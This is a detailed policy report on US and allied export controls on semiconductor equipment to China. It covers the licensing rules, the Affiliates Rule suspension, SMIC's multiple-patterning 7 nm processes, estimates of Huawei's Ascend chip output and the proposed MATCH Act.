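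An exception lets American and allied companies send HBM with a density below 3.3 to packaging plants in China that American or allied companies own and run, if they track what goes in and what comes back. The HBM entry does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. The processor's classification applies instead, so under this rule HBM could still enter China inside a chip too slow to count as a controlled AI chip.

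### One order, worked through

Suppose a Chinese company makes 28 nm chips in one building and 7 nm chips in the building next door, and it orders a deposition tool from an American supplier for the 28 nm building. Whether the supplier needs a licence depends on the tool, the buyer and what the company does in the two buildings.

The supplier first checks the control list. If the tool is one of the advanced types in 3B001, it needs a licence for China even if the factory makes only 28 nm chips. If it is an ordinary deposition tool, the list does not generally require a licence for China, and the supplier then checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List. If the buyer is not listed, whether the tool needs a licence depends on the factory.

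Under the rules, a facility is a building, so an advanced production line in a neighbouring building does not by itself create a licence requirement. It does if the two buildings are physically connected in a way that lets chip production run across both. Under a red flag that BIS added in 2024, connected buildings count as one facility unless the exporter can show that the destination building takes no part in advanced production. BIS tells exporters in this situation to ask for an advisory opinion.

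| What the American supplier finds | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced tool in 3B001, building makes only 28 nm chips | Yes | Case by case |
| Advanced tool in 3B001, building makes 7 nm chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Ordinary tool, buyer on the Entity List | Yes | As the buyer's listing provides |
| Ordinary tool, unlisted buyer, separate building that makes only 28 nm chips | No | – |
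| Same, but production runs across both buildings | Yes, unless BIS accepts that the 28 nm building is separate | Presumption of denial |
| Same, but the supplier cannot learn what the building makes | Yes | Presumption of denial |

The fourth row applies only if the supplier also knows of no other forbidden user or use, such as a military one. A presumption of denial in any row can become a presumption of approval if there is an equivalent foreign tool outside US control.

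The supplier's location matters too. If a Japanese company ships the advanced tool from Japan, the new foreign direct product rules do not require a US licence, and Japan's own list applies instead. If a Malaysian company ships the ordinary tool, those rules apply only if the buyer has a footnote 5 mark.

If the Chinese company moves the tool from the 28 nm building to the 7 nm building after delivery, it has changed the end use, and US rules treat that as a new transfer that needs its own licence. Moving a tool from a warehouse to the factory it was always meant for does not count as a new transfer. One commenter in 2023 doubted that Washington could control what happens to equipment once it is in China. BIS answered that the rules already cover such transfers and that toolmakers usually have staff on site, so BIS depends heavily on suppliers to notice them.

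### Letters and a suspended rule

As of early December 2026, BIS had not followed the 2024 package with another set of tool controls on the same scale, but it continued to act against individual factories. The 2022 rule allows it to tell a company directly that a particular shipment needs a licence, without publishing anything. Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters to at least a handful of suppliers, believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, ordering them to halt certain shipments to two sites of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker.

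One of the sites, Fab 6 in Shanghai, shows how difficult the factory test can be to apply. The website of Hua Hong's foundry business describes it as a 28/22 nm factory, but people familiar with the matter say the company had been developing a 7 nm process there since the previous year. A supplier who relied on the website would have placed the order in the "no licence" row of the table. The letters settled the question for those who received them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, welcomed the letters but argued that they would work only if they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. According to Newsmax, Hua Hong may also be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones, an objection the industry has raised before.

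#### The Affiliates Rule

A listing traditionally applied only to the company it named. When BIS listed SMIC in 2020, it had to name ten affiliates separately, and any subsidiary that BIS missed or SMIC set up later could keep buying. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 to close this gap. The rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more.

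According to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*, the exporter adds together the stakes of all listed owners, so 30 percent held by one and 20 percent held by another is enough. Stakes held through intermediate companies count as well. A listed company that appoints the board but owns 40 percent does not trigger the rule, because control alone is not enough. Where listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if they come from the smaller shareholder, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. If one of the owners is subject to a foreign direct product rule, so is the subsidiary. A minority shareholder with a footnote 5 designation could therefore bring foreign chipmaking equipment for an unlisted factory under US law.

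The rule was in force for about six weeks. In a trade truce reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. The US suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was due to end on 9 November 2026.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce by two months. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to match on 5 November, and the suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS did not change the rule itself, so the requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that they must still look into a customer's ownership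 when they know that a listed company holds a share.

The gap that BIS identified in 2025 is therefore open again. Chinese restrictions on rare earths were damaging enough that Washington traded away, at least for a time, a measure it had justified on security grounds.

### Penalties

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC. In 2021 and 2022 the company had sent ion implanters through its South Korean subsidiary without the licences that SMIC's listing required. Ion implanters shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. BIS also fined Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, $1.5 million.

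The Applied Materials case came under the Entity List, not the tool rules of 2022 and later, and the penalty came about four years after the shipments. The Entity List is public, and SMIC was on it. Penalising a supplier under the factory test would be much harder, because BIS would have to establish what a particular building was making and that the supplier knew or had reason to know it. This may be one reason why BIS has come to rely on naming companies and, in Hua Hong's case, individual factories.

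## What SMIC and Huawei made with the tools they had

When BIS set its threshold for logic chips at the 16/14 nm node in October 2022, SMIC was already shipping 7 nm chips. TSMC had made Huawei's phone chips until US controls stopped it in late 2020, and Huawei then had to buy Qualcomm chips that worked only on 4G networks. In late 2023 Huawei launched the Kirin 9000S, a 7 nm phone chip that it designed and SMIC made with DUV machines and multiple patterning.

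### SMIC's process up to 2026

SMIC's successive 7 nm processes are called N+1, N+2 and N+3. The Kirin 9000S used N+2. Huawei moved to N+3 in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030, and in 2026 SMIC also used N+3 for the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest AI chip in production. SMIC publishes little about these processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly from laboratories that cut the chips open and measure them. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs one such laboratory, STEEL, which published its study of the Kirin 9030 in June 2026 (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*).

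The finest wires on the Kirin 9030 have a half-pitch of about 16 nm, compared with 20 nm on N+2. Two passes with an immersion machine reach 19 nm at best, so SMIC needed another method. The measurements suggest that it deposited a film on the sides of each printed line and then repeated the process, turning one line into four. The transistor fins show signs of the same method. STEEL Team and colleagues infer that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart and ends up with fins 32 nm apart.

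An immersion machine can easily print lines 128 nm apart. The difficulty is depositing and etching the films evenly and keeping every step aligned. Tom's Hardware warns that yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, can collapse in the wiring layers once alignment errors pass a certain margin.

The STEEL team compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and N6 fits 108 million. SMIC reached this density partly through layout, for instance by placing the electrical contact directly above the active part of the transistor instead of beside it. But SMIC needs quadruple patterning for the layers where TSMC needs only double, so its process is more complex and expensive for about the same density.

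TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its newest AI chips, is about twice as dense as N+3. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* places N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and TSMC was already making 5 nm chips for Huawei in 2020. The fastest core on the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt. Some of that efficiency gap comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's process.

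Analysts disagree about how much further SMIC can shrink its transistors. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times in December 2026 that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. STEEL Team and colleagues think one more step is possible, to about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which would match TSMC's 5 nm process. They expect it to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3, because more layers would need quadruple patterning.

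#### Stacking instead of shrinking

Huawei's answer is to stack. The Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026, consists of two dies bonded face to face, one for computing and one for cache memory. According to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), this raised density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. (Huawei counts transistors differently from the STEEL laboratory, so its figures are comparable only with each other.)

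The new density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Photographs published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) show that the chip has two dies of about 121 mm² each. Each die is nearly as large as the whole Kirin 9030S, so the new chip uses almost twice the silicon. Averaged over both dies, the density is 119 million transistors per mm², lower than before. One analyst who studied the photographs thinks the cache die is still made with the older N+2 process. Stacking does shorten the wires between parts of the chip, and Huawei reports that its processor cores use 41 percent less power at the same performance. Huawei's AI chips will not use the technique until 2030, according to the research group Epoch AI (2026).

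### How many machines China has

SMIC makes all these chips on lithography machines from ASML. The Hindustan Times cites an unattributed estimate that Chinese factories had at least 340 DUV machines in December 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

The 340 are probably only immersion machines, since China has many more DUV machines than that. ASML's China manager, Shen Bo, put the total at around 1,400 in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*, although his figure included measurement machines. SemiAnalysis notes that "DUV" covers several kinds of machine going back to 1988, most of them useless for advanced chips. An immersion-only count would also fit an estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. ASML shipped 129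 immersion machines in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its sales of them, which suggests that about 90 went to China in that year alone.

Much of the buying came just before new restrictions took effect. In June 2023 the Netherlands announced licence requirements for ASML's better DUV machines, which took full effect on 1 January 2024. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* reports a 1,050 percent jump in China's lithography imports that November. The share was still almost 50 percent in the first half of 2024, according to Bits&Chips, so stockpiling doesn't explain all of the buying. The NXT:1980i, which can help make 7 nm chips, remained legal to sell to many Chinese factories. By the first nine months of 2026, China's share of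 ASML's revenue had fallen to 19 percent.

Fedasiuk and Torres also estimated that the 90 machines bought in 2024 could process "several million" wafers a year. Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it never stops. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them take two to four passes. At roughly 100 passes per wafer, the 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year. The higher estimate is possible because not every step needs an immersion machine.

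Both numbers are upper limits, because no factory runs its machines without pause and Chinese factories also need these machines for 28 nm chips, of which they make about two-thirds of the world's supply. But both are so far above what Huawei needs for its AI chips that the number of machines is unlikely to limit Huawei. Persuaded by this argument, some members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would ban most sales and servicing of immersion machines in China. Chinese firms could not yet replace these machines, since they planned to build only about five of their own in 2026, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

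### What a low yield costs

Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that making advanced chips with older lithography tools yields about 40 percent usable chips, compared with the usual 80 percent. The effect is easiest to see with a particular chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, contains two computing dies of about 665 mm² each. A standard approximation gives the number of dies of area A that fit on a wafer 300 mm across:

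dies per wafer ≈ π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For a 665 mm² die, this gives 106 − 26, or 80 dies per wafer. The table uses a round, illustrative processing cost of $10,000 per wafer and excludes packaging losses.

| | 40% yield | 80% yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable dies per wafer | 32 | 64 |
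| Ascend 910C chips per wafer | 16 | 32 |
| Cost per usable die | $313 | $156 |
| Wafers needed for 600,000 chips | 37,500 | 18,750 |

Halving the yield halves the number of working dies from each wafer, which doubles the cost of each die. If the extra patterning also makes the wafer 50 percent more expensive, each die costs three times as much. This would be a serious handicap for a phone chip, but an AI chip sells for far more. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950, and its two dies would make up only a few percent of that price even at the higher cost.

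Low yield also limits output less than one might expect. Huawei planned to make 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At a 40 percent yield, that would take about 3,100 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A Nikkei Asia report cited in MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) put capacity for all of China at only 20,000. Huawei's plan would use 7 percent of the larger estimate or 16 percent of the smaller. SMIC has other customers for these wafers, including Huawei's own phone business and the AI chip designer Cambricon, which aimed for 500,000 chips in 2026.

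Yield also depends on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the relation is:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's 7 nm defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly double TSMC's. At that density, a 665 mm² die would have a yield of 39 percent, close to the insiders' figure. Half the density would raise the yield to 63 percent, so the "usual" 80 percent probably refers to smaller dies or a cleaner process.

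For the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank each die to about 400 mm². At the same defect density, the yield rises to 57 percent and a wafer gives 82 usable dies, with over 50 percent more usable silicon than the larger dies did. N+3 may well have more defects than the older process, but that would make the advantage of a small die even greater.

SMIC is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to completion, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. This delays any increase in output and any improvement that depends on testing finished chips.

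### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes production figures for Ascend chips. The main estimates combine leaks about Huawei's plans with models of how many dies and how much HBM it can get.

| Source | Year | Ascend chips | What the figure is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Estimate from supplies of dies and HBM |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Estimate |
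| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Forecast from September 2025, Chinese HBM only |
| Gulf News (Bloomberg) | 2026 | 600,000 | Huawei's plan, 910C only |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Estimate, all models and all memory |

The 2025 figures agree, and Patel and colleagues reject a much lower reported number of 200,000. But the 2025 figures are weak evidence about SMIC, because Huawei relied heavily in 2024 and 2025 on Ascend dies made by TSMC. It had obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of export controls.

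Its memory was foreign as well. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks of HBM by the time the December 2024 controls took effect. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and the deadline for full compliance. Chinese firms had also rushed to buy ASML's machines ahead of controls, but over a longer period.

#### Why the 2026 estimates differ

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so the 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected the stacks to run out by the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on the Chinese memory maker CXMT. They thought CXMT could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for the 250,000 chips at the lower end of their forecast.

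Epoch AI's figure looks six times as high, but the two models largely agree about Chinese HBM. Epoch AI divides its 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

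Only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese HBM, about what Patel and colleagues predicted. Half the total are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to work without HBM. The 950PR handles the early stage of answering a query, when the model reads the prompt. This stage needs a lot of computing but less memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei found a narrower use for it. Epoch AI also estimates that the foreign stockpile will last into 2026, and it calls its estimate of smuggling "highly speculative".

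The figures are also hard to compare because some count dies and others count chips. The same Bloomberg report gave Huawei's 2026 plan as up to 1.6 million dies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The 910C and the 950 each use two dies, so that is at most 800,000 such chips. Bloomberg also described 600,000 910Cs as roughly double the 2025 output, which implies that Huawei made about 300,000 that year, less than half the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated. The supply of 910Cs in 2025 is therefore less certain than the agreement in the first table suggests.

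Chip counts also overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT performs about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 2026 output into the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's into 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The comparison uses theoretical speeds, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real difference larger.

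### Whether the controls hold

People who think the controls work can point to that 4 percent. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, largely because SMIC cannot get EUV machines and TSMC's best process will remain about twice as dense as SMIC's. Even Fedasiuk and Torres, who want much stricter controls, estimate that China's current capacity is only 1 to 2 percent of the US-led chip industry's.

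The low output is weaker evidence for the tool controls than it first appears, because the immediate shortage is in HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory for all its potential dies, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026. If so, the December 2024 control on memory is mostly responsible for holding down the number of chips. The tool controls better explain why each chip is slow. They may also limit CXMT's production of HBM, but CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy important ones from Japan.

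The argument that the controls failed starts with the 16/14 nm limit that BIS set out to impose on Chinese chipmaking. SMIC has since improved its 7 nm process twice and put it into mass production. Bernstein estimates that Huawei's phone chips are now about three years behind Apple's, down from four in the previous generation. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, which would make sanctions on SMIC alone less effective.

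Critics who argue that SMIC learned to do without EUV because of the controls are partly right. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and with one it would have had little reason to push quadruple patterning this far. But TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, so the basic method was already known. It is also an expensive method that companies with access to EUV are giving up. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures because it was more cost-effective. Huawei's experience with stacking may prove more valuable, since Nvidia is expected to stack its own chips from 2028.

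One side is mostly measuring output and the other technical ability. A better test would be the number of Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2027 and 2028 with SMIC dies and Chinese HBM, once the foreign stockpiles are gone. Epoch AI expects production of these chips to reach the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. A much higher number would mean that the controls had only delayed large-scale production. If output stayed near Epoch AI's forecast even though CXMT was making plenty of HBM, SMIC would be the bottleneck, and the tool controls would deserve more of the credit for limiting output than they do now.

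To tell these cases apart, analysts would need SMIC's monthly wafer starts and yields on N+3, and the number of immersion machines it uses for advanced layers. They would also need to know what SMIC charges Huawei and how much the state pays, since a factory that loses money on every wafer can expand only as long as someone covers the losses. Even complete figures would leave some of the disagreement unresolved, because they can't show what SMIC would have built if it had been free to buy EUV machines.

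## Dutch and Japanese controls and the MATCH Act

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on Dutch immersion machines, and Chinese factories also buy many Japanese tools, especially from Tokyo Electron. The US rules of December 2024 exempt shipments from both countries, so Dutch and Japanese law mainly determines what China can buy there. The two governments tightened their rules in 2023 after talks with Washington, but neither copied the US system. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the remaining gaps. By 4 December it was close to being added to the annual defence bill.

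### The Dutch licence rules

The Netherlands had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by letting a single licence lapse. It had no similar control over DUV immersion machines, and Russia could block their addition to the Wassenaar list. However, the EU's regulation on dual-use goods lets a member state add its own items for public security reasons. The Dutch government used this power to require export licences, from 1 September 2023, for some deposition tools and for any immersion machine with a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which means ASML's NXT:2000i and later models.

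ASML already held licences to deliver such machines until the end of 2023. Shortly before the licences expired, the Dutch government partly revoked one for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a few Chinese customers.

The rule did not cover the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, which BIS put under US control in October 2023 if they were going to be used to make advanced chips. In September 2024 the Dutch government added them to its own list. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its results. Because BIS defers to a country that controls the same equipment, the Dutch government took over licensing decisions for these machines. The Dutch requirement is broader in that it applies whatever the buyer plans to make. In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measurement and inspection tools to its list.

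None of these rules mentions China. In May 2026 the trade minister told parliament that Dutch and European export control is country-neutral and that the government judges each application on its merits, and he stressed that a control is not a ban (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts Chinese factories' purchases of DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, after the first Dutch rule was fully in force.

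### Japan's 23 categories

Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and covers 23 categories of equipment. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for annealing and inspection. The emphasis on deposition reflects what Japanese companies sell, but it also serves the purpose of the controls, since multiple patterning relies heavily on deposition.

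The requirement applies to all destinations. Exporters can use a simplified licence for 42 countries and territories, but shipments to China need individual approval. The Japanese government, like the Dutch, said it was not targeting any one country.

The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports based on the tool being sold, while the United States also considers who is buying it and which factory will use it. This accounts for most of the differences in the table.

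| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Advanced tools on the control list; for advanced factories, any item under US rules | EUV and the better DUV immersion machines; some deposition, measurement and inspection tools | The 23 categories of July 2023 |
| Destinations | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | All destinations outside the EU | All, with simplified licences for 42 |
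| Review | Presumption of denial for advanced factories | Case by case | Individual approval for China |
| Named companies | Entity List | No equivalent list of chipmakers | A list of end users that pose weapons risks, but no general bar on chipmakers |
| Servicing | Licence needed at advanced factories and for listed companies | Allowed | Allowed |
| Staff | Americans need a licence to help advanced factories, unless they work for a US or allied company | No equivalent | No equivalent |

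If a Chinese company making 7 nm chips wants an ordinary cleaning tool that no country lists as advanced equipment, an American supplier needs a licence because of what the factory makes. A Japanese supplier can generally ship the tool from Japan without one.

### The servicing gap

The same difference applies to servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot service tools in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even when their own governments would no longer let them sell the same machine.

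The exemptions BIS gave allied companies and their American staff help keep this gap open, so even an American engineer at ASML can repair a machine at SMIC. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines sold before the Dutch rules took effect. The administration was also sending Alan Estevez, who was in charge of export controls, to the Netherlands. More than two years later, ASML was still servicing those machines.

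It is unclear how much China would lose if the servicing stopped. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate tools, swap parts and prevent breakdowns. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the tools could be out of use within a year without this help, but doubts it. Most of the field engineers are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, so the factories could hire them if their employers left, probably at a higher salary.

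SMIC is in a different position from Jinhua, which was in serious trouble soon after its foreign engineers left in 2018. Jinhua was still getting a new plant to work, while SMIC has run immersion machines in volume for years and knows them well.

Parts are harder to replace than people. The laser in an immersion machine wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and there is already an unauthorised trade in copied parts. Nobody outside the industry, and perhaps nobody in it, knows how long a factory using substitute or copied parts could keep its machines accurate enough for quadruple patterning. A machine with slightly worse overlay might still be good enough for 28 nm chips but ruin the yield at 7 nm.

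### What the MATCH Act would do

Congress has considered several versions of the bill. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) dates from April. In June, the House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) as an addition to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final version. Press reports suggest that it is closer to the June text, because it gives allies eight months and requires a licence for servicing instead of banning it.

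#### The countrywide control

Under the June text, the Commerce and State departments have 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and components that no "country of concern" makes in high volume and at comparable quality. Those countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and others can be added. The list must include everything in 3B001, the entry for the most advanced tools, and in 3B002, which covers test equipment. It must also include a class of lithography machines from 3B993, an entry for less advanced tools. The bill widens that class by dropping one of the entry's technical limits. Van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, described the result as a ban on exporting any immersion machine to China.

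Strictly speaking, it is a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. It applies to all of China, so a factory that makes 28 nm chips for cars is subject to the same rule as one that makes 7 nm AI chips. Existing factories owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, such as the Korean-owned memory plants, are exempt.

The Senate bill names five kinds of tool, including immersion machines and tools for cobalt deposition and cryogenic etching. The House dropped its own blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Under the Senate bill, a tool would stop counting as a chokepoint only if Chinese toolmakers met 75 percent of demand from the countries of concern and their product was good enough that chipmakers elsewhere would accept it in place of the market leader's.

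#### Companies and factories

A second set of controls covers "key" facilities and applies to practically any item, not only chokepoint tools. In the June text these are:

- factories in a country of concern that make advanced chips, apart from existing foreign-owned ones
- all facilities of SMIC, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC, if US end-user or end-use rules already restricted the company on 1 January 2026
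- all facilities of Chinese toolmakers

The Senate version adds Huawei and Hua Hong by name, along with anyone that has a joint venture or research agreement with a covered company. In the June text, Hua Hong's factories are covered only if they make advanced chips. Its Fab 6 in Shanghai would probably qualify if reports of a 7 nm process there are correct, but the government would have to establish that first.

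#### The deadline for allies

The United States would start talks at once with every allied country that makes chokepoint equipment. The June text sets this timetable:

| Days after enactment | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 90 | Agencies finish their review of tools and factories |
| 120 | They report to Congress on the talks and on any incentives that might help |
| 240 | Commerce publishes rules for American tools; agencies certify that all allied suppliers have matching controls, or list those that do not |
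| 300 | Last possible deadline, after a single extension of up to 60 days |

Commerce can grant the extension only if an ally is taking concrete, verifiable steps. The Senate version allows 150 days and a possible 90 more, for a maximum of 240 days, which is the June text's deadline without an extension. If the President signed the June text at the end of December 2026, allies would have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension.

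An ally does not have to copy the American rules. The June text accepts other controls and licensing policies with the same practical effect.

#### What happens if they refuse

If a country is on the list at the deadline, Commerce must extend US controls to that country's tools. The bill suggests removing the exemptions that BIS gave allies in 2024, claiming jurisdiction over the machines directly, or restricting what toolmakers may do with essential American components. The last method could work even if a court or a foreign government rejected US jurisdiction over the whole machine, because ASML needs the components.

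The bill treats a foreign machine as subject to American export controls if it has any controlled American content or contains a chip presumably made with American technology. The 25 percent threshold that stopped American officials in the EUV case would no longer matter.

The Senate version gives the government more discretion not to extend controls. Before extending them, the government must certify that it has exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. The June text requires no such certification and makes the US controls automatic, but it expires after five years, while the Senate version has no end date.

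Both versions let the United States lift its controls once an ally adopts matching ones, but require it to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own.

#### Servicing

The drafts differ most on servicing, which they define broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. The Senate version requires a US licence for servicing and directs the government to deny it, while the June text requires the licence without setting a presumption of denial. However, one passage, directly after another that sets a presumption of denial for exports, calls for the agencies to certify each year that the United States and its allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the same standard in every country or the same standard as for exports, so it is unclear whether the presumption of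 denial also covers servicing.

The table shows how the two drafts would treat ASML if the Netherlands did not adopt matching controls.

| What ASML wants to do | Rules in early December 2026 | Senate text, April | House text, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese-owned 28 nm factory | Dutch licence, case by case | US licence, policy of denial | US licence, presumption of denial |
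| Repair an immersion machine at that factory | Allowed | US licence, policy of denial | US licence |
| Repair an immersion machine at SMIC | Allowed | US licence, policy of denial | US licence |
| Sell an NXT:1980i to an existing Korean-owned factory in China | Dutch licence, case by case | Exempt from the new control | Exempt from the new control |

As the second row shows, the countrywide control covers servicing chokepoint tools as well as selling them, so the Senate version would cut off repairs at ordinary Chinese factories too.

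### The sponsors' case

The bill's sponsors come from both parties and argue partly on grounds of fairness. American toolmakers already give up sales and service work that their Dutch and Japanese competitors can accept. The industry made this complaint to BIS in 2023, and the bill would address it by restricting the competitors instead of loosening controls on American companies. The June text also specifies that nothing in it directs the government to adopt controls that the allies do not match in practice.

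Another argument for the bill is that a Chinese company can get around the factory test by buying a machine for an old production line and later moving it to an advanced one. Supporters think the bill would prevent this by covering whole companies as well as single plants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The countrywide control goes further by keeping the machines out of China altogether. BIS has struggled to enforce the factory test, which is probably the strongest reason for a simpler rule.

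The allies' position is also strongest in lithography. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that in April John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, urged the State Department to act because ASML planned to start shipping more DUV machines to China that autumn.

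Finally, some in Congress don't trust the executive branch to keep the controls. A statute would stop a president from trading away the tool controls the way the Affiliates Rule was traded away in 2025. ChinaTalk considers the bill almost permanent for this reason, although a version that expires after five years would not be.

### Objections and replies

#### Who decides on Dutch exports

The Dutch government says that it shares the security concerns but that each country is responsible for its own export law. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to raise this with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, as Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. By late November he was blunter, telling the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill went much too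 far, according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

The EU has taken the same position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that allies must agree on controls, not impose them on one another, and that there was "no leakage" from Europe, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. The claim about leakage does not really answer the MATCH Act's sponsors, who object mainly to machines that ASML sold to China legally.

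The "same practical effect" provision would let the Netherlands comply without naming China in its law, but the Netherlands would still have to refuse nearly every Chinese application for an immersion machine. That is hard to reconcile with case-by-case review, which the Dutch government says follows from EU law. So the two sides disagree about which exports to allow as well as about who decides.

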